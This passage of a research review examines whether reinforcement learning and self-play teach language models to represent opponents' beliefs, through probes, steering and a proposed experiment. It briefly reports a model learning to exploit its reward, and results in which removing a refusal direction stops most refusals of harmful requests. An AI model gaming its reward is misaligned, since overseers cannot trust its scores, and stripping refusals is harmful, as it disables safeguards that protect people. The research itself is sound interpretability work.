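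Their audit found shortcuts in four of eight datasets: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi. Zhu and colleagues had used ToMi as a second source of stories for their probes, so a shallow cue may have helped those probes too. On the other four datasets, Zhong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked well. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on OpenToM:

| Training | OpenToM | OpenToM after edits that change the answer | ToMATO (a different dataset) |
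|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.0% | 67.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 66.0% | 56.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 70.4% |

The edits were small, such as changing "like" to "dislike". Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM, so writing out the reasoning seems to matter. A model trained only on first-order questions scored 74% on second-order ones, up from 46% without training.

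The three studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest, and the outcomes differed because of the training data. Lu and colleagues trained on datasets with shortcuts and tested mostly on datasets with shortcuts, so they saw improvement almost everywhere. Sarangi and Salam trained on the same kind of data but tested on OpenToM, where the shortcuts didn't help. When Zhong and colleagues trained on ExploreToM, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%, similar to the drop Sarangi and Salam had found.

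It is less clear how much models learned from the better data. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised accuracy by 43 points on OpenToM itself but by only 3 on ToMATO. The gain on ExploreToM was 9 points, but ExploreToM is one of the datasets with shortcuts. The audit can also miss subtler cues, because it relies on rules proposed by a language model and on simple features of the wording. Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning fell by 17 points when the stories were edited, which suggests that OpenToM also contains some cues.

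*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) is the newest study of this kind and uses Noor's story as its example. The model has to write an if-then rule before answering, such as "if Noor thinks the milk in the pitcher is oat milk, she will make the drink with it". Averaged over five Qwen2.5 models and four datasets, reinforcement learning with rules scored 74.2%, against 67.0% with free reasoning. For the largest model, most of the gain came from two datasets with known shortcuts. Rules added 12 points on Hi-ToM and 11 on ToMi, but less than 2 on BigToM and OpenToM, where free reasoning already scored above 90%. The reward checked only the answer and the format, so a model could receive it for writing a rule it did not use, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

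### What language models take away from self-play

Self-play differs from both kinds of training because nobody supplies the right answer or a fixed opponent. In *SPIRAL*, models played noughts and crosses, three-card Kuhn Poker, and a simple trading game. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge, although the games contained no such questions. The researchers attribute the improvement to reasoning habits that help in both the games and the tests, such as working through cases one at a time.

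The researchers also tested the models on unfamiliar games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of these games, Truth and Deception, sounds like a test of modelling people:

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| After self-play at noughts and crosses only | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| After self-play at all three games | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
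| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |

Noughts and crosses has no hidden information and no conversation, yet practising it produced most of the gain at Truth and Deception. Instruction tuning without any self-play produced almost as large a gain. The base model lost 99.8% of its dice games, which is hard to do through bad strategy, so it was probably failing to give valid moves. Self-play may have partly taught the model to follow the rules of any game and answer in the required form.

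Later projects have also mostly looked for improvements in reasoning. *Stratagem* (2026) rewards reasoning that is not specific to one game and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. In *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 26 new games. Imitating a larger model's play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%. None of those tests includes questions about what a person believes or intends. The imitation stage also makes it harder to tell where a model's ability to represent its opponent came from, because it could have learned this from the larger model before any self-play.

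*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Its training included a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, specifically to teach the model to recognise intentions. Training Qwen3-4B on three games improved its results by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi and by 28.7% on a harder form of poker. But the model's partners in the Hanabi tests were copies of itself. Copies can do well together by sharing habits that a person wouldn't understand, as did the agents that gave colour hints a private meaning. The other tests covered mathematics and question answering.

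*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the project closest to ordinary social life. Qwen2.5-7B played every participant in conversations between people with conflicting aims, such as one who wants fried chicken and one who is trying to eat healthily. GPT-5 scored each conversation, and the score was the reward. In conversations with the original model, the trained model did better on persuasion, empathy and willingness to compromise, none of which was rewarded separately.

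These scores measure how the model talks. A reply that acknowledges someone's feelings can earn marks for empathy even if the model has misjudged what the person wants. Jiang and colleagues also report that the model learned to exploit the reward. They did not stop the conversation to ask the model what its partner was trying to achieve and compare the answer with the partner's actual goal. This test was possible because each participant's prompt describes only its own role. No person took part in the evaluation.

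*MINDGAMES* (2026) is an arena built to test how well agents attribute beliefs and model opponents, using games such as Codenames and Secret Mafia. It has assessed 944 agents from 76 teams. Its games demand more social reasoning than noughts and crosses, but a win in them raises the same question as a win at hide-and-seek.

### Why winning cannot identify an opponent model

Three players could do equally well against the win-stay, lose-shift program for different reasons. The first alternates between left and right without representing the opponent. The second has learned from human text that people tend to repeat what worked and drop what didn't, and expects the program to do the same. The third learned this pattern only by playing the program in training. All three make the winning move in every round after the first, so their scores from then on don't show whether a player has a model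 of its opponent or where it learned that model.

Changing the opponent helps distinguish a player that simply alternates from one that forecasts its opponent's moves. A program that learns patterns would soon beat the first, while the second could adapt. Xie and colleagues recommend this sort of test, in which simple habits and belief tracking lead to different moves. The test is much less useful for separating inherited from acquired knowledge, because two players with the same expectations will make the same moves wherever those expectations came from. Even an opponent that behaves unlike any person would not settle the question, because a model could work out its strategy during the match with a general ability to find patterns.

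We can't tell from a higher score after training whether the model has learned more about its opponents or has begun to act on what it already represented. Learning more about the opponent can't explain the result for the seeker whose payoff rose while its predictions got worse. The same doubt applies to belief questions, where Lu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may activate reasoning skills from pretraining.

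In self-play, a model's score can also stay flat while it learns to model its opponent, because both sides improve together. The model in *SPIRAL* won between 50% and 53% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself at the start, middle and end of training. Its record would have been much the same whether it had learned to predict its opponent in detail or learned nothing about it.

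## Comparing a model's internals before and after training

Comparing a model's activations before and after training is a more direct test of what it has learned about its opponents than its win rate, which leaves that question open. No published study appears to have made this comparison for a language model's representations of other agents' beliefs or strategies, using competitive training. Existing comparisons cover other subjects, such as board positions, true statements and harmful requests. Their methods are still useful, because the same measurements would work for opponents and can mislead in the same ways.

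### Frozen and refitted probes

The invented activations for Noor's story can illustrate the basic problem. Before training, the protagonist probe has the weights (1, −1). Suppose training then flips the sign of the second entry of every activation:

| Story | Statement | Correct label | Activation before | Activation after | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
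| Noor sees the swap | oat | 0 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Noor misses the swap | almond | 0 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Noor misses the swap | oat | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The frozen probe no longer separates true statements from false ones, because it gives 0.98 to one of each and 0.50 to the other two. A refitted probe with the weights (1, 1) does as well as the original did before training. A researcher who used only the frozen probe would wrongly conclude that training had destroyed the information about Noor's belief. The refitted probe shows that the information is still there, but on its own it would not reveal that anything had changed.

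Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gives two formulas for measuring this kind of movement. The first compares directions. At one layer of one checkpoint, let d be the average activation for one class of examples minus the average for the other. Then

direction cosine = (d_before · d_after) / (‖d_before‖ ‖d_after‖)

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not changed, and 0 means the old and new directions are at right angles. In the example, d is (2, −2) before training and (2, 2) after, so the cosine is 0.

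The second formula ignores the labels and compares the two checkpoints' activations, h_before(x) and h_after(x), for the same input x:

representation drift = 1 − average over x of cos(h_before(x), h_after(x))

The four cosines in the example are 0.8, 0, −0.8 and 0, so the drift is 1. Drift can be large even when the belief direction doesn't change, because it also includes changes unrelated to beliefs. Both formulas assume that each entry in one activation corresponds to the same entry in the other. This is reasonable when one checkpoint was trained from the other, but not when the two networks started from different random weights.

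### Perfect decoding after a rotation

Nabi applied these measures to Qwen3-0.6B and a version that another developer had trained on school mathematics with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The probes had to distinguish 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions, using the activation at the end of each prompt.

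At the best layer, refitted probes were 99.75% accurate before training and 99.5% accurate after it. Their AUC was 1.00 both times. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. But the direction cosine averaged only 0.45 across the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 around layer 15. The weights of the separately fitted probes had almost the same average cosine. Drift rose from 0.01 at the first layer to 0.51 at the last.

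Nabi concludes that the information remained but its geometry changed. It is unsurprising that the information remained, because a classifier that used only the words in each question, not the model's activations, reached an AUC of 0.99. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so a probe would succeed on almost any network that still encoded the words in its input. A score of 1.00 also leaves no room for improvement and can hide a moderate loss.

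The change in geometry is better supported, but it lacks a baseline. Nabi calculated the direction on the same checkpoint in two ways, from class averages and from probe weights, and the results had an average cosine of only 0.85. Many directions work equally well when two classes are this easy to separate, but a fall to 0.45 is probably too large for this to explain. Comparing directions from random halves of the questions, on one checkpoint, would show how much of the fall is noise. Nabi also acknowledges that the cosine can't show whether this particular direction rotated or all directions changed.

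It is also uncertain how much of the rotation came from reinforcement learning. The trained model's listing, Featherless' *Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think* (2025), gives its starting point as Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction-tuned model. There is also a pretrained release, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which Hugging Face's *Model Card for sft-gsm8k* lists as the starting point for another developer's model. Nabi calls the untrained checkpoint the "base" model without saying which release it came from. If it was the pretrained one, the comparison also includes the changes from instruction tuning, which can be large, as the probes for characters' beliefs showed.

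Nabi did not apply the old probe to the new checkpoint, so there is no frozen-probe result. We can estimate one by assuming that each class spreads equally in all directions around its average. If a refitted probe separates the classes by d′ standard deviations, a probe along the old direction separates them by d′ × cosine, and

frozen-probe AUC = Φ(d′ × cosine / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an easy distinction with a d′ of 6, a cosine of 0.45 still gives a frozen-probe AUC of 0.97. For a harder one, where the refitted probe has an AUC of 0.85, d′ is 1.47 and the frozen probe's AUC falls to 0.68. The same rotation could therefore leave a probe for mathematics problems nearly intact and ruin a probe for an opponent's belief.

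A frozen probe can also lose accuracy without rotation. If training shifts every activation by the same amount, the probe's scores all move up or down together, and the old cut-off no longer separates "true" from "false" correctly. The shift doesn't affect AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so reporting AUC alongside accuracy would distinguish a shift from a rotation.

### Reinforcement learning on solved positions

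In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) had better control over their checkpoints because they did the training themselves. They used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose moves in tic-tac-toe, saving a checkpoint every 300 steps.

During training, each model saw one position at a time and never played an opponent. Its reward depended on whether its move was legal, correctly formatted and among the best according to *minimax*, a method that finds the best move assuming both sides play perfectly. A program had already used minimax to solve all 5,478 reachable positions. This reward gives a model no reason to learn about a particular opponent. For example, a diagonal trap could be a good gamble against someone who always overlooks diagonals, but it would earn no extra reward. The study is evidence about how reinforcement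 learning changes a model's representation of a game, and only indirectly about its representation of opponents.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The AUC columns come from linear probes that Nagar and Tan refitted on each checkpoint at a middle layer. The prominence columns measure how far apart the groups of boards lie on the main axis of a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 12, relative to the spread within each group:

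| Property of the board | AUC before | AUC after | Prominence before | Prominence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 | 274 | 2,330 |
| Pattern along a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 | 11 | 39 |
| Strategic situation | 0.686 | 0.684 | 82 | 194 |

The strategic situation is the property closest to an opponent model. Its categories include positions where the player can force a win and positions where the player must block an immediate threat. It was only weakly decodable before training and no more decodable afterwards, and its decodability was also roughly unchanged in the other two models. A probe with a hidden layer decoded it slightly better, but its AUC did not improve with training either (0.75 before and 0.73 after). The first two properties were already perfectly decodable, so their AUC could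 not rise.

Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning neither added nor removed information about these concepts, but changed which of them dominated the middle layers. The evidence for that reorganisation is weaker than it appears from the prominence figures. The map comes from t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together but distorts larger distances, so the map's main axis has no fixed meaning. Nagar and Tan also measured, without the map, how much of the variation along the activations' first principal component each property explained. Whose turn it was explained 0.15 of the variation before training and 0.06 after, which agrees with the map. The stage of the game explained about 0.20 both before and after, so this check did not reproduce the more than eightfold rise in the table.

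The model's play improved far more than its probe scores did. It chose a best move in 8% of positions before training and 72% after. However, the untrained model produced a legal move only about 12% of the time, so much of the gain came from learning to play legally. In positions with at least five legal moves, the strongest version of the model found a best move 64% of the time, compared with 39% for choosing a legal move at random. The model therefore also got better at choosing among legal moves, which needs an explanation if it had no better information about the strategic situation.

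The model may have made better use of what it already represented. Or it may have worked out the situation while writing its reasoning, whereas the probes read the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. In Das and Dube's experiment, reasoning greatly improved a model's recognition of a cooperative opponent, so a probe placed before the reasoning could miss most of what a model infers about another player. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this limit. They also chose most of the probed properties in advance, so training could have added a concept they did not test.

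### Where the trained model makes its decision

Nagar and Tan also tested which activations the trained model uses to choose its move. They built 100 pairs of boards. The two boards in each pair differed only in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. Without patching, the model played the best move for the board in its prompt in 72 cases and the other board's best move in 10. When they replaced the activation at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 with the one from the other board's run, the model played the other board's best move in 66 cases. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

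They infer that the decision takes place in the late layers, downstream of the middle layers that training reorganised. The patch supports only the narrower claim that information about the move reaches the answer position somewhere between layers 21 and 25. Before then, the information may be held at other tokens, as the drink's name was in the lookback mechanism, and this patch would not affect it there. The middle layers could therefore still compute much of the decision, and patching the tokens that describe the board would test this.

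We also can't conclude from this result that training moved the decision, because the result covers only the trained model. The untrained model rarely played a legal move, so we would have learned little from running the same test on it.

Steering showed a clearer gap between decoding and use. In this task, the numbers 1 to 9 stand for X's moves and 10 to 18 for O's, so the model has to know whose turn it is to give a legal answer. Probes could read whose turn it was perfectly. Nagar and Tan then tried steering the model by adding the difference between its average activations for X's turn and O's turn, at six layers and several strengths, but this never made it switch from one range of numbers to the other. Perfect probe accuracy therefore did not yield a direction that controls the answer, even though the answer depends on whose turn it is.

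### Directions that transfer and directions that don't

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran the frozen-probe test that Nabi left out. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. Their direction for truth was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. They fitted it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, which covered a different subject.

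The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Llama. The steering score is the share of the largest possible shift towards the opposite answer ("TRUE" or "FALSE") that adding or subtracting the direction achieved:

| Test statements | Refitted probe | Frozen base-model probe | Steering, own direction | Steering, base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
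| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The old direction works about as well as the new one for both reading and steering. We would expect this if training left an inherited representation in place, and it is stronger evidence of this than a refitted probe alone could give. It also shows that post-training doesn't always cause the rotation that Nabi found.

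Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, then either removed that direction to stop refusals or added it to cause them. These are the percentages of requests that each model refused:

| Model | Harmful: unaltered | Harmful: own direction removed | Harmful: base model's removed | Harmless: unaltered | Harmless: own direction added | Harmless: base model's added |
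|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

The base model's direction mostly failed, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. They discuss one exception, the Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning, which refused 85% of harmless requests when they added the base model's direction. The Qwen model is arguably another exception, because removing the base model's direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%.

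The poor transfer may have occurred because the two directions represent different things, rather than because a refusal direction rotated. The base version of Llama refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the contrast between harmful and harmless requests may have picked out harmful content in the base model and the decision to refuse in the tuned one. Similarly, a probe trained on the label "the opponent is bluffing" might detect unusually large bets in the starting checkpoint and something closer to intent after self-play. A low cosine between the two directions would then reflect this difference in what the probe detects.

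### Patching between checkpoints

Du and colleagues also copied activations from one checkpoint into the other. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Within each model, they copied activations from the true statement into the false one and mapped which of them moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". The maps for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on every set of statements.

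The copies between models were less symmetrical. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. A model's earlier layers can be thought of as writing information that its later layers read. Copying from base to tuned therefore tests whether the tuned model's later layers can still read what the base model wrote, while copying the other way tests whether the base model's later layers can read what the tuned model writes.

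Success in the first direction shows that the tuned model can still read the old representations. Failure in the second shows that the tuned model produces some representations in a form the base model can't use. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training kept the old knowledge representations and developed new ones. The results fit that conclusion, but the tuned model may only represent the same facts in a different form. The results would also look similar if post-training had changed the overall scale of the activations and the base model tolerated the mismatch less well than the tuned model. Du and colleagues present the results as heat maps with no overall success rate, so it is hard to judge how often the backward copies failed.

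Refusal directions transfer better from the instruction-tuned model to the base model than the other way around. Du and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that an instruction-tuned model's refusal direction also works in the base model. The base model's later layers can therefore turn that signal into a refusal, although its earlier layers seldom produce the signal on their own. Post-training may have taught the model when to produce a signal it could already respond to.

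A model may inherit part of its ability to model an opponent from its starting checkpoint and acquire the rest in training. Suppose that adding a direction from the model after self-play to the starting checkpoint's activations makes the checkpoint play as if its opponent were bluffing. The ability to respond to a bluff would then be inherited, even if self-play taught the model to recognise one. A probe for bluffing that is refitted after self-play might be more accurate than one fitted before, and a researcher who looked only at the probes could credit self-play with both abilities.

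### Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning

Du and colleagues compared models that had gone through several kinds of training, so their results can't be assigned to one of them. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics and programming, using GRPO for some versions and supervised fine-tuning for others. For seven concepts, including sycophancy and power-seeking, they measured how far apart the average activations for positive and negative examples were after training, relative to before:

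separation ratio = ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ after training / ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ before training

A ratio below 1 means training pushed the two classes closer together. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ratio below 1 for several concepts, while reinforcement learning left the ratios close to 1. The models' behaviour also changed more after supervised fine-tuning, by an average of 5.0 percentage points per measure, compared with 1.5 points after reinforcement learning.

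This is consistent with the large rotation that Nabi found after GRPO training. The separation ratio compares only lengths, so a direction can turn by 60 degrees while its ratio stays at 1. A full comparison also needs the cosine, which measures the change in angle.

Elcock and colleagues say their reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty may also partly explain the preservation. When they added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning, the separation between classes partly recovered. Two self-play runs on the same games could therefore preserve different amounts of the starting model's representation of people, depending on how strongly each run penalised change.

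All of these methods require researchers to choose a concept first. A *crosscoder* removes that requirement by learning one list of features that describes the activations of two models at once, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with tuned versions. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores each feature by dividing the length of its direction in one model by the total length of its directions across the models. With two models, the second model's score is near 1 if the feature is specific to that model, near 0 if it is specific to the first, and one half if they share it. According to the paper, a common training penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

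A feature that seems specific to the trained model therefore needs to be tested separately. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested such a feature in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned to call software tools by reinforcement learning. Steering with that feature alone produced the full effect on tool use. After self-play, the same approach could reveal an opponent feature that nobody had thought to probe for, such as the private meaning of a colour hint in Hanabi.

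### The missing comparison for opponents

Several projects have done parts of a before-and-after study of opponent representations. Sobotka and colleagues probed models during games but did not train them. Xie and colleagues trained models on a game but studied their moves and stated beliefs without probing their activations. Jaderberg and colleagues fitted new probes at several stages of competitive training, but their Capture the Flag agents had no language pretraining from which to learn a model of people.

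*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a model learning Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal in which modelling other players is important. It extracts features from more than 6,000 records of play across the training run. These features describe the text of the games, and the researchers did not analyse the trained model's own activations. The features can therefore show that the model began to negotiate differently, but not whether its representation of the other players changed.

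The closest result comes from *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which uses Avalon and Werewolf, games where some players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others try to identify them. Training on wins alone gave unstable results. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. The researchers then rewarded models for correctly naming the hidden roles from partial transcripts, and accuracy rose in every model family with a completed run. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%.

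They also measured how Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended on how much of the game it had seen. The Avalon figures are accuracies, and the Werewolf figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missed werewolves and false accusations:

| Evidence available | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
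| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model did worse as evidence accumulated, but after training it generally did better. Some of the overall gain in Avalon could come from guessing that players are loyal. Loyal players outnumber hostile ones under the standard rules, so calling everyone loyal would be right about 60% of the time. Guessing this way can't explain an accuracy of 85%, so the trained model must be using the transcript.

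But all of these figures come from the model's answers. The untrained model may already have represented who was hostile and failed to report it, just as the models in other games reported less about their opponents than probes could decode. Or training may have taught it to infer who was hostile from votes and accusations. Probes for the hidden roles could be refitted at each checkpoint on the same transcripts. Their accuracy would tend to be similar at both checkpoints in the first case and higher after training in the second. Higher accuracy would still not show what competition teaches, because the successful training rewarded the model for naming the roles, not for beating opponents.

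## An experiment that would separate inherited from acquired models

To find out what competition teaches a language model about its opponents, researchers would have to train the model with a reward only for winning and compare its activations before and after training. The experiment proposed below would do this, and most of its parts come from published studies.

The experiment needs a game in which one player's knowledge matters to the other. Suppose a program puts an item in one of five boxes, either in the morning or in the evening. One player, the seeker, watches the room at one of those times and sees which box the item goes into only if the two times match. The other player, the hider, knows both times. The hider can leave the item where it is, or give the seeker 0.2 points to move it secretly to another box. The seeker then opens one box and takes a point from the hider if the item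 is inside.

The hidden variable is whether the seeker knows where the item is when the hider makes this choice. If the seeker doesn't know, a perfect hider never moves the item, because moving it loses points and gains nothing. If the seeker does know, a perfect hider moves it with some probability m. The item is then in the box the seeker saw with probability 1 − m, and in each of the other four with probability m/4. The hider is hardest to exploit when these probabilities are equal, which gives m = 0.8.

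### Four hypotheses

A language model can probably track the seeker's knowledge to some extent before it plays, using what it learned about people from text. Self-play could then do one of four things:

- *Reuse*: the model tracks seekers with the same representation it uses for people in stories, and self-play changes neither the representation nor its influence on the model's moves.
- *Stronger use*: the representation stays the same, but it has more influence on the model's moves.
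- *Addition*: self-play builds a separate representation of what opponents know, and the one for people survives beside it.
- *Overwriting*: self-play turns the representation of people into one of opponents, and the model gets worse at tracking what people know.

The model could win more often under any of these. Under reuse, for example, it might simply get better at comparing payoffs, which was Llama's main weakness in the matrix games.

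### Training arms

The researchers would start from both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, because instruction tuning alone can raise probe accuracy by 20 points. They would train copies of each in four ways, and train one further network from random weights:

| Arm | What the model does | What a comparison with self-play isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Plays both roles against itself | |
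| Fixed opponent | Plays the same game against a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint | An opponent that keeps improving |
| Single-player task | Makes the same kind of choice with no opponent | Having an opponent at all |
| Imitation | Learns to reproduce the transcripts of the self-play games | Choosing moves and being rewarded for them |
| From scratch | A network with random weights plays against itself | Pretraining |

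In the single-player task, a sprinkler replaces the seeker. It runs in the morning or in the evening, and an item put in its box while the sprinkler is running will rust unless the model pays to move it. The model still has to check whether two times match and decide whether to move the item, but there is no other agent whose knowledge it could track. Without this task, researchers could mistake an improvement in how the model represents matching times for an improvement in how it represents minds.

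*SPIRAL* is a useful template because it compared self-play with fixed opponents and with imitation, using both base and instruction-tuned models. Its results also show how the control arms can go wrong. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5% and then levelled off. Using a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint as the opponent avoids the worst of these problems because the two sides begin equally strong.

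The imitation arm in *SPIRAL* learned from 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so it differed from the self-play arm in both the training method and the games. The proposed arm is a stricter control because it uses the self-play run's own transcripts, in their original order. It may still change the model for unrelated reasons, since Elcock and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning disturbs existing representations more than reinforcement learning does. Every arm should at least have the same number of updates and the same penalty for moving away from the starting model.

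Base models often fail to make legal moves, so each run should begin with a short warm-up on the single-player task. The researchers would copy the resulting checkpoint into the four arms and test it for the "before" measurement. They should also test the original model, in case the warm-up changed how it represents people.

The network trained from scratch cannot process English, so it would play using a small set of symbols for times, boxes and moves. Training it would test whether the game alone is enough to produce a representation of the seeker's knowledge. But the dimensions of its activations do not correspond to those of the language model's, so a frozen probe trained on one network cannot be applied to the other.

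### Matched test sets

Every language-model checkpoint would read the same recorded prompts. Otherwise, a model might seem to represent its opponents better only because its own games had become easier to follow. The four test sets ask the same question about different kinds of player:

| Test set | The other player | What the player does after seeing the item |
|---|---|---|
| People in stories | A character, such as a brother looking for a hidden present | Whatever the story says, or nothing yet |
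| Human players | Volunteers playing as the seeker | Whatever they choose |
| Self-play opponents | Checkpoints from the self-play arm | Whatever training has taught them |
| Scripted opponents | A program that behaves unlike people | Always opens the next box along |

In all four sets, the seeker knows where the item is only if the two times match. If the researchers use all four combinations of times equally often, neither time alone predicts the answer. As with Noor's belief, a linear probe that finds only the two times separately can be right in at most 75% of cases.

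The human games would have to be new, because Xie and colleagues used algorithms and GPT-5.4 as opponents. Volunteers may look away or forget, so the researchers should ask each one afterwards which box the item went into.

Human and self-play seekers may use the same knowledge differently. A perfect seeker would open the box it saw only 36% of the time, because it expects the hider to have moved the item. People might open that box more often because they trust what they saw. To separate the effect of a seeker's behaviour from that of its identity, the researchers could also present the same transcript while describing the seeker as a person, a copy of the model or a simple program.

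### Probes and steering

The researchers would first fit a probe to stories at the starting checkpoint and apply it unchanged to all four test sets at every later checkpoint. They would then fit a new probe for each combination of checkpoint and test set.

The steering test needs two directions, added to the model at two checkpoints. One direction comes from stories at the starting checkpoint, and the other comes from self-play opponents at the trained checkpoint. Adding either one should make the hider more likely to move the item, as if the seeker knew where it was. Du and colleagues made part of this comparison with their truth and refusal directions. The labels and order of the options should vary, so that a direction that only promotes the word "move" is not mistaken for one that represents the seeker's knowledge.

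### Erasing the representation of people

A further test is whether the seeker's knowledge is still decodable after the researchers remove the directions that carry what people in stories know. These directions make up the human-belief subspace. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. They also give the smallest linear edit that achieves this:

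r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts this correlated part from x.

The invented activations for Noor's story make a simple example. Their average is (1, 1), and they already vary equally in both directions, so erasing Noor's belief means removing whatever lies along (1, −1):

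| Story | Statement | Activation | After erasure | True for Noor | True for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | almond | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | no | yes |
| Noor misses the swap | oat | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | yes | no |

Each of the two remaining activations now belongs to one statement that Noor believes and one that she doesn't, so no probe can recover her belief. The oracle probe still gives 0.88 for (2, 2) and 0.12 for (0, 0).

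The researchers would fit the eraser on stories, apply it to activations from the games, and refit a probe for the seeker's knowledge. If the probe did nearly as well as before, that would suggest the model represents the seeker's knowledge largely outside the human-belief subspace. However, the eraser is guaranteed to work only on the kind of activations used to fit it, so some information would probably survive in the games even if the model used one representation for everyone. Running the same test on games with human players, and at the starting checkpoint, would show how much information to expect to survive for that reason.

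Erasing an equal number of random directions gives another baseline. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An earlier erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which they attribute to the method damaging other useful features. A method that erases too much could therefore make the model seem to depend more on its representation of people than it does.

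Erasing the human-belief directions at every layer also tests whether the model uses them to play. The method fits an eraser at one layer, passes the edited activations to the next, and fits another there, so later layers cannot simply restore what earlier ones lost. If the model still moved the item mainly when the seeker knew where it was, it would not need those directions to play.

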